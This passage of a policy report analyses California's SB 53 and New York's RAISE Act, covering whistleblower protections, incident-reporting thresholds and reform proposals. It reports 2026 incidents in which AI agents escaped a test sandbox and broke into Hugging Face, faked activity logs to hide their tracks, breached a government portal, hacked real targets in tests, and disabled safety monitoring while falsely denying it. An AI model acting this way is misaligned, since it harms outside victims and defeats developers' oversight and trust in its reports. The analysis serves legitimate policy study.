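| **What they may report** | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; false or misleading statements about managing it | A danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; violations of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules | An unreasonable or substantial risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Not applicable |
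| **Whom they may tell** | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or an employee able to investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus a manager; the employee able to investigate must also be a covered employee | The developer or the Attorney General | Not applicable |
| **Anonymous internal process** | Required | Required of large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |

Some of California's changes expanded protection by lowering the casualty threshold and giving employees the right to report any violation of SB 53's new rules. The changes reduced protection mainly by narrowing who could use it.

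That loss came at the end of the session. The news site San Francisco Public Press found that between 2 and 5 September, legislators replaced dozens of lines with wording that restricted the protections. Wiener told the site that he couldn't recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to their reputations and finances if insiders revealed proprietary information.

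New York removed its rule against retaliation, which would have been strong in some ways. It would have protected people who only threatened to disclose a danger, and applied even if the company had broken no law. A company that retaliated would have owed each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation.

The RAISE Act's whistleblower protections were already gone from the text that the New York State Assembly and Senate passed in June 2025, so Governor Hochul's negotiations in December didn't remove them. Legislators probably cut them on 9 June, the date Plural Policy (2025) gives for the bill's second amended version. The first amended version, which it dates to 16 May, probably still had them, because the California committee described them in September, with $10,000 penalties, and its footnote links to that version.

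The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten sections in the final law, and none is about employees. MultiState says whistleblower protections were among the parts of earlier drafts that were dropped. Individuals also can't sue under the act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, fills much of this gap. Legislators had already expanded it to cover former employees and individual independent contractors, according to the New York State Senate's text of the change. LawAI notes that, unlike California's general law, it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no law has been broken. Employees in New York therefore don't have to estimate whether more than 50 people might be hurt.

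A freelance red-teamer in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, even though only California has an AI whistleblower law. But both states' general laws protect people only from those they work for. The independent researcher doesn't work for any of the three companies, so these laws don't stop the companies from closing her accounts.

### Are the critics right about SB 53?

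The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. Those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. SB 53 protects fewer kinds of workers and fewer kinds of reports.

SB 53 can protect employees who report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, so the site went too far in claiming that it usually protects them only afterward. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the law uses that term to help define who is a covered employee, not what they may report. An engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of model weights is covered before any theft happens, and she can report such a danger while there is still time to prevent it. Wiener told the site that he believed the protection applied before or after harm, and the statute supports that reading.

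An employee who reports a danger has to guess whether a court will later agree that it could have reached the damage threshold. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reports because cautious employees may stay silent when the answer is unclear. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy argued that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage, though the reasonable-cause standard is easier to meet than that.

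William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing employees would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The Public Press pointed out that SB 53 doesn't directly address such terms. The law's ban on contracts that prevent reports should still cover an agreement that stops a current covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The ban wouldn't protect public criticism, and it is less clear whether it covers former employees, because the section doesn't mention them.

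Gandhi defended the narrowing as a compromise. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit where people can take sensitive information, but SB 53 already does that. Its protected reports go to government or stay inside the company, and covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. Excluding contractors adds little secrecy and leaves out many of the people companies hire to find flaws.

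Existing law answers the critics better. Section 1102.5 already protects every employee who reports a violation, and Luskin acknowledges that California courts let employees sue over firings that go against public policy. Most AI workers therefore have more protection than SB 53's definition alone would give them. The clearest gaps are for contractors, and for employees outside safety work who learn of a serious danger that breaks no law. For example, if Redfern had made no promises about jailbreaks, its salesperson could have no clear protection for telling the state about this one, even knowing that it might kill hundreds of people.

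## Did the reporting rules cover the AI incidents of 2026?

The reporting rules did not cover most of the AI incidents of 2026. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it physically injures someone. AI agents broke into several companies and at least one government system that year, but there are no public reports that they physically injured anyone. The most likely exceptions are two cases in which OpenAI's agents seem to have misled OpenAI, because deception can be reportable even if it causes no harm. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it defines reportable incidents the same way and would probably have covered the same ones.

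Cal OES gave a public verdict on the break-in at Hugging Face. The other legal classifications below are interpretations of SB 53's wording based on public facts, and Cal OES or a court could disagree with them.

| Incident | Known harm | Who disclosed it, and when | Closest kind of critical safety incident | Did Cal OES get a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face**, July 2026 | Break-in at a company; no known injury | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI days later | Loss of control for the break-in; deception for the falsified logs | Not publicly known; Cal OES said the hack fell below the threshold |
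| **RubyGems**, May 2026 | Hundreds of unwanted software packages, some of which tried to steal credentials | Became public only after the Hugging Face break-in | Loss of control | Not publicly known |
| **Australian Medicare portal**, June 2026 | Unauthorised access to a government system | Australia's government learned of it in September | Loss of control | Not publicly known |
| **Anthropic's cybersecurity tests** | Break-ins at outside organisations; a malicious package in a public repository | Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September | Loss of control, though even that is doubtful | Not publicly known |
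| **OpenAI's weakened monitoring**, autumn 2026 | No known harm outside the company | OpenAI on 20 October | Deception | Not publicly known |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular online library of AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Days later OpenAI revealed that the attacker was a group of its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

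OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the models inside a closed network, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

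The agents caused limited harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

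At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who helps run the homeland security division of Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That seems right for the break-in itself. The agents left the network their developer had confined them to, which is a natural example of a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. SB 53 also lists autonomous cyberattacks among the possible causes of a catastrophe, but nothing suggests that this one did close to $1 billion in damage.

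It is harder to tell whether the agents deceived OpenAI. According to METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, they faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the faking meets the first three of the five conditions for reportable deception. If they were only trying to make their test results look valid, it might not, because the law requires the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

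The fourth condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would falsify their logs, so this condition is probably met. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception.

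The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a good argument that it did, since hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control, attacked another company and hid some of the evidence. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get test answers. On balance, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the falsified logs, even though it didn't have to report the break-in.

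The reporting duty also depends on whether the models involved were frontier models. OpenAI publicly released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it didn't intend to release. Public data doesn't show whether OpenAI trained that internal model with more than 10^26 operations, according to recommendations published alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

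Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, so he may not have considered the falsified logs. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't answer the question about deception.

### Would an earlier draft have caught it?

The July 2025 drafts of SB 53 would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. They made any deception of this kind reportable, whether or not it raised the risk of catastrophe, so the falsified logs could have been enough. They also covered a loss of control that damaged property, and the machines that Hugging Face had to rebuild might have counted as damaged property. Legislators removed both provisions in September 2025, ten months before the attack.

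Wiener told Mission Local he believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. He is probably right, because the bill listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. However, OpenAI would still have had to accept that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

A broader duty might have led to a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. LawAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to after 9 July.

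If the law had required a report whenever a model got around its developer's controls, and the alert had counted as discovery, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, which may have been too late. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, at least nine days before the break-in. But staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have recognised a reportable incident, in which case the earlier deadline would not have helped.

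### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download code written in Ruby. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to LawAI.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

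Both cases look like a loss of control without an injury, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report of either. Even a large leak of medical records might not have made them reportable, because a loss of privacy isn't a bodily injury and it would be hard to show that it amounted to $1 billion in property damage.

Other laws can fill part of this gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and that publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. These rules depend on who lost data or money, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, without such a loss, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

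The two cases also show a problem that a lower harm threshold wouldn't solve. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI was often slow to discover or disclose what its agents had done. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical", yet it didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

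In September, outside researchers identified attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, on targets including Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). The researchers could have sent their findings to Cal OES, but the office would not have been required to read them.

### Anthropic's tests

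Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, including those of three companies, during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents over the summer. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

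Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the targets were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If Anthropic is right about concealment, none of the cases can count as deception under SB 53, however dangerous the behaviour was.

It isn't clear that Anthropic lost control of its models. OpenAI's agents left a network that the company had tried to keep them inside, whereas Anthropic's models were carrying out the kind of task they had been given, but against the wrong targets. The question hardly matters under the current law, because nobody is known to have been injured, but it would become very important if legislators dropped the injury requirement without defining "loss of control".

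The same goes for a milder case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to practise on a dummy version of a US visa form. The dummy didn't load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 unfinished applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself told the federal government. SB 53 almost certainly didn't require it to tell California, and it is hard to see why a law on catastrophic risk should.

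### The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's 20 October account describes the best candidate for a reportable incident, although no one outside the company is known to have been harmed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents in two recent cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

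SB 53 probably covers only one of the two cases. An agent that openly weakens monitoring has subverted a control but hasn't deceived anyone, so the law doesn't cover it. The agent that denied what it had done deceived its developer. OpenAI could argue that the agent didn't use deception to subvert the monitoring, because the denial came afterwards. But a false denial can keep staff from restoring the monitoring, which seems close enough to what the law describes. The agents were also following routine instructions, which suggests that they weren't in a test designed to elicit deception.

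Whether OpenAI had to report the case then depends on the last condition, that the manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Without knowing why its agent disabled a safeguard and denied doing so, OpenAI can't easily rule out a higher risk, but the lack of an explanation doesn't demonstrate one either.

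LawAI argues that developers can't make this judgement with confidence. The October case supports that, since two careful lawyers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Filing a report would have been safer, because a report needs only four pieces of information and stays confidential. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed one.

### How many reports has Cal OES received?

There seems to be no public count of the incident reports submitted to Cal OES. Its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what developers and the public can submit, but a copy from May 2026 contains no figures. Cal OES doesn't have to produce any until its first annual report, due on 1 January 2027.

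Statements from officials and lawmakers don't help much either. Snow's statement concerned only the Hugging Face hack. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Two weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico, that none of the summer's incidents had triggered the law. Cal OES may still have received reports, since a developer could have reported one of those incidents voluntarily, or reported others that never became public.

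Without a count of incident reports, nobody outside the state government can tell whether developers are obeying the law. Even with a count, it would be hard to be sure, since a dozen reports might reflect dangerous models or just cautious companies.

Without these figures, it is also impossible to check whether the high threshold protects Cal OES from a flood of trivial reports, as its defenders say. If the office received only two or three reports in 2026, it could probably handle more, but it might already be struggling if the public sent it thousands of complaints about chatbots.

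The public also can't infer what Cal OES knew about the risks. OpenAI has to send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries might have contained a warning about models escaping from tests, but they are confidential too.

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 26 September it had also warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The state might have wanted to know about many of these events, but OpenAI's disclosures don't show how many met SB 53's definition.

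The annual report may do little to show whether the rules covered these incidents. Besides keeping developers anonymous, Cal OES must omit anything that would compromise their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. It should at least be able to publish the total number of incidents reported.

### Why keep the threshold high?

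The strongest reason for a high threshold is that agents can now cause many small incidents very quickly. If OpenAI had needed to file a separate report for each organisation it warned, it alone would have sent Cal OES more than 100 reports. It also isn't obvious how to count incidents. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, one for each system the agents entered, or one for each of the 700 agents.

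Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people have to check by hand. They add that wider mandatory reporting can increase the burden on companies and officials. Cal OES has to review every report a developer sends, so false alarms would take time away from serious cases.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument about a proposed national incident database. He warned that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and might not produce much useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

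Thierer also thought that reports could lead to lawsuits. That is a realistic worry in California, where the Attorney General can see incident reports and sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack became public. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit that proposed the database, replied that good reporting reduces legal risk, because a company that learned from incidents and improved has evidence that it acted responsibly. This is true of a company that fixed the problem, but it would be less reassuring to one whose report showed that staff had seen a warning and let the test continue.

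Even Jeanmarie suggested leaving near misses to voluntary reporting and requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. The Working Group also advised California to start with a narrow definition and revise it as evidence came in. The incidents of 2026 provided a great deal of evidence.

Views on capacity may also change as Cal OES gains experience. Ziosi and others expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to make sure the government is told enough about serious ones. Michael Chen, one of their co-authors, has since joined Cal OES.

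### Why lower it?

Near misses show how a system can fail before a failure becomes a disaster. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat them as evidence about risk. When they reviewed AI rules in April 2026, they found no binding framework that required near-miss reports.

The Hugging Face incident is a good example of what people could learn from such reports. It was a near miss only in terms of the harms that SB 53 counts, since a company was actually attacked. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says the investigations that followed identified concrete lessons about what must change to make AI systems safer.

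Those investigations were voluntary, and OpenAI limited them. The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. A report to the state would have given officials a reason to start asking about both without waiting for the company to choose what to publish, although SB 53 requires too little detail for the report alone to have answered those questions.

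The other main objection to an injury requirement is that developers often can't see the harm that follows an incident. Gomez and colleagues raised this objection about stolen weights. They call the problem "detection asymmetry" because the victims can see the harm but not its source.

OpenAI had a warning in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't know where it would lead. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If the agents had attacked a hospital, doctors might have been treating patients while OpenAI, the only company that knew about the escaped agents, thought it had nothing to report.

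Gomez and colleagues designed their own criteria so that a loss of developer control, a theft of model weights or help with a weapon of mass destruction triggers an alarm whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The Hugging Face attack happened after their study, but the loss-of-control criterion seems to cover it.

Their results suggest that a rule can cover events before harm occurs without covering everything. Of the ten incidents in their test, five called for full escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for no international response. One of the alerts concerned an exposed database for a platform used by AI agents, where little harm had occurred but much more was possible. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin called for no response because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The test is only modest evidence about how many unnecessary reports a rule would produce, since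 the researchers chose the incidents themselves and used only ten. They were also deciding when countries should coordinate, which calls for a higher bar than telling a state office.

### Where a lower threshold wouldn't help

Any rule that requires reports only after a particular event would not cover some harms. Gomez and colleagues cite psychological harm from chatbots as an example. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This did not begin on a particular date, and a rule that treated it as an incident would require constant reporting.

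They suggest adapting the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report any abnormal rise. This is sensible, but it would create a monitoring system rather than lower the reporting threshold, and it needs better data than anyone outside the companies has now.

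The reporting rules also don't cover incidents involving less powerful models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes this as more concerning than the Hugging Face attack and calls for independent incident reporting that includes open models. If criminals built such a worm from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 wouldn't require anyone to report it, no matter how much damage it did.

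Europe's experience suggests that clear wording matters as much as a low threshold. The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents mainly by the harm they cause. LawAI says "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI told EU regulators about the Hugging Face incident but not the RubyGems one, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

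### Is the injury requirement worth keeping?

The events of 2026 make it hard to defend requiring reports only after somebody gets hurt. The worry about receiving too many unimportant reports justifies limiting reports to confirmed events, defining those events clearly and letting developers combine related ones, but it doesn't justify that delay. If OpenAI could investigate its agents' activity well enough to warn more than 100 organisations, it could also have sent the state a short report covering all of them.

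The reporting threshold could also fall somewhere between a single injury and every minor malfunction. European financial firms judge computer failures on several measures at once, such as whether they affect more than 100,000 clients, last longer than 24 hours or cost more than €100,000. A similar test for AI could require reports of a large break-in but not of 20 unfinished visa forms.

It is less clear whether companies should have to report near misses with no outside victim. Requiring reports of all of them would bring in many ambiguous cases and might make engineers less willing to look for problems. Voluntary reporting with legal protection may work better, provided that companies use it. Cal OES is right that not every cybersecurity incident at an AI company should be reportable, but a company should tell the state when its own models escape and attack someone else, even if no one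 is injured.

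## Who can change the reporting rules, and could federal law replace them?

No agency in California can widen the list of events that developers must report, so widening it would take a new law. New York's DIGIT can probably add reporting duties by rule. Congress could override, or preempt, both states' laws, but the president can't do so with an executive order alone.

### What California's agencies can change

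SB 53 itself defines a critical safety incident. Its reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets Cal OES adopt only regulations that would allow developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's.

Cal OES can still interpret unclear terms. It could publish guidance explaining that an agent has escaped its developer's control if it leaves the network it was confined to, and most developers would probably follow it. But Cal OES couldn't use guidance to remove the requirement that somebody be injured.

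The California Department of Technology advises the legislature every year, but only on who must follow the law, which a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly calls the "scope of entities subject to the bill". The department might recommend a lower computing threshold, for example, but it has no duty to consider whether developers should report stolen model weights before the theft leads to injury. Cal OES doesn't have that duty either, since its annual report only has to describe the incidents it reviewed.

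The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to that month's analysis for the California State Assembly. By September, legislators had removed this power and given the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. They apparently wanted to make such changes themselves. In the findings of the enacted law, which AGORA reproduces, they wrote that "additional legislation may be needed" if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

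### New York's broader power

New York's definition of a critical safety incident is also in the statute, so DIGIT probably can't remove the injury requirement. But it could create a second kind of report. For example, it could require developers to tell DIGIT within two weeks if one of their models breaks into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

A developer could challenge that rule in court by arguing that legislators deliberately limited reports to more serious events. DIGIT could reply that they also allowed it to ask for more, and that a separate report would not change the definition. DIGIT seems to have the better argument, but a rule requiring follow-up reports would be safer because the statute specifically mentions information about what happens after an incident.

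| Possible change | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove the injury requirement from the definition** | New law | New law |
| **Require a separate report of break-ins that hurt nobody** | New law | Probably a DIGIT rule |
| **Require a follow-up report on the cause and the repair** | New law, though Cal OES can ask for more detail in the first report | DIGIT rule |
| **Regular official advice on changing the law** | Department of Technology, yearly, on who is covered | DIGIT, in its annual report, on any part of the law |

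### Should an agency be able to widen the definition?

Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that lawmakers could let agencies widen the reporting criteria, because that would be faster than passing a new law. The events of 2026 support their suggestion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August Cal OES announced that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. With the power to change the threshold, Cal OES could have started writing a new rule that week. Instead, the governor asked for advice in September, received it in November, and at the end of that month was still looking for enough support to call legislators back.

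An agency normally has to consult the public before it adopts a rule, which narrows the difference in speed. But it can start at any time of year and doesn't need a political deal first.

One reasonable objection is that elected legislators should decide which events a company must report if it can face a $1 million fine for not reporting them. An agency could also narrow the definition under a governor who disliked the law. Legislators could address both problems by letting Cal OES add events but not remove them, and by making each addition expire after two years unless they confirmed it. The legislature would keep the final decision, and Cal OES could close a known gap without waiting for it to act.

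### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws* (Chen, 2026). Constantin points out that OpenAI had opposed the law. Its change of position makes it harder for other developers to argue that stricter rules are unworkable, although companies often support reform in general and then oppose a bill's details.

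Newsom responded to the incidents on 18 September with an executive order. He could not amend SB 53 this way. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts, and to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
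- having developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders regularly checking that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

The kill switch came from the vetoed SB 1047, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

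The fourth change would deal with the main gap that the 2026 incidents exposed, but it covers only loss of control. In the invented case of Redfern's stolen weights, the company would still have had nothing to report until the thieves injured someone. The change would also be hard to draft, because "loss of control" may not describe the Anthropic cases. A new law would need to define the term or describe the events directly.

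### The November report

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released in Washington, D.C., on 18 November, went further than the order. In his announcement, he summarised its reporting proposal as "Expand safety incident reporting". His list of proposals doesn't specify which further events developers would report, or how soon.

The proposals on outside testing are clearer. Independent testers would have to check companies' models at every stage, from training to release. This would be a much bigger change than restoring the audits legislators dropped in 2025, because outsiders would examine the models themselves and start before release. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework.

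Two further proposals would give the state emergency powers. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Incident reports would matter more if the state had these powers. Cal OES can currently do little with a report except review it and pass it on, but an office that could order a shutdown would need to hear about an escaped model within hours.

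Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, supports the recommendations and has promised to move quickly on legislation. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Other supporters include the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "excellent".

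Newsroom America drew on two releases from the governor's office, so its account quotes only supporters. Opposition is likely. CalChamber and the technology trade groups objected to vague reporting triggers and compliance costs in 2025, and independent testing at every stage would cost far more than anything in SB 53. The Trump administration also opposes state regulation of frontier AI. Kuang reported that Trump called demands for slower AI development a "conspiracy".

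Some campaigners think the report is too cautious. It states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", and proposes a standby power that the state could use once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. *Newsom*, a page on the campaign website AI Special Session, supports turning the recommendations into law but calls for the cap to take effect at once, because the danger may become clear too late.

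Only the legislature can adopt most of this. Newsom could call a special session before he leaves office, but legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one as of 26 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Newsom said that week, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." If legislators wait for Becerra and pass an ordinary bill in 2027, it will probably take effect in January 2028, just as SB 53 took effect in the January after Newsom signed it. Developers would follow the present definition for another year.

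### Improvements that may not need a new law

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others is mainly a guide to making SB 53 work as written, including choices such as how much detail a safety framework should contain. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Ziosi and others describe SB 53 as a first step, so they are sympathetic to reform, but the report's summary doesn't propose a new definition.

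The report carries some weight because Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group, helped write it. After they finished their work on the report, Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, joined OpenAI. Both now work for companies that the law regulates.

Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states, which also wouldn't require the legislature to act. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Sharing reports would let one state warn others about a danger that nobody outside the company could see. But it wouldn't produce any new reports, so New York may have nothing to share if a break-in hurts nobody and involves no reportable deception.

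The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would produce more reports, but New York's legislators would have to pass it first.

### How a federal rule could replace reports to Cal OES

SB 53 contains a federal-equivalence clause, which would let developers follow a suitable federal reporting rule in place of California's. Suppose that in 2028 Congress requires frontier developers to report the same four kinds of incident to a federal agency within ten days, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The clause would work in four steps:

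1. **Designation.** Cal OES decides whether to adopt a regulation accepting the federal law. The law must have reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. This one should qualify, but Cal OES doesn't have to designate it.
2. **Declaration.** Redfern tells Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal law. A competitor that makes no declaration carries on reporting to Cal OES.
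3. **Deemed compliance.** California treats Redfern as obeying its reporting section to the extent that Redfern obeys the federal law. If Redfern files its federal report late, it breaks SB 53 as well, and California's Attorney General can sue.
4. **Revocation.** Redfern can withdraw its declaration. If Congress later extends the deadline to 60 days and the law is no longer equivalent, Cal OES must revoke its regulation. Redfern then has to report to Cal OES again.

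Redfern can rely on the federal law until Cal OES revokes the regulation. If the office is slow, a weakened federal rule could therefore stay in place for months, and the clause sets no deadline for checking.

The federal rule doesn't have to require that California receive the reports. If every large developer chose the federal route, Cal OES might receive no incident reports from them, and legislators would learn very little from its annual report. Cal OES could reduce this risk by designating only federal rules that give the state access to the reports, since it is free to refuse the others.

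The clause also accepts federal guidance documents, which companies can normally ignore and the federal government cannot enforce. Once Redfern declared that it would follow designated guidance, California could enforce it, because failing to meet the guidance's standards would violate state law.

A designation would affect only the reporting section. Redfern would still have to publish its safety framework and send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, because those duties are in a different section. In New York, Redfern would still have to report to DIGIT within 72 hours unless the state had separately accepted the federal rule.

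No good candidate for designation seems to exist yet. CISA's cyber-incident reporting rules concern attacks on critical infrastructure, so they would probably not meet the requirement of being intended to address catastrophic risk from AI. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme that lets companies give the government early access to their models, but it concerns testing before release.

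### How preemption would differ

Under the equivalence clause, California decides whether a federal rule is good enough and can later reverse that decision. Congress could override the state rules without the agreement of Cal OES or DIGIT, because under the US Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law.

A federal law's effect would depend on whether Congress made its reporting requirements a minimum or a maximum. A weak law might require reports only of incidents that killed more than 50 people. If that were a minimum, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would continue to apply, and Redfern would still have to report a model that dangerously deceived its staff. If it were a maximum, the states could no longer require that report, even by passing new laws.

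Newsroom America reported that Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House instead called for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

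### What Trump's executive order can do

Trump's December 2025 order threatens the state laws but doesn't repeal or suspend them. CSIS describes two of its main tools, a new task force to challenge state AI laws in court and possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

To block SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, since the president's disapproval is not enough. If the task force won, the result could be worse for incident reporting than a new federal law, because a court can strike down a reporting duty without replacing it.

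Funding limits would work more slowly. California might repeal SB 53 to qualify for a federal grant, but developers would still have to report until it did.

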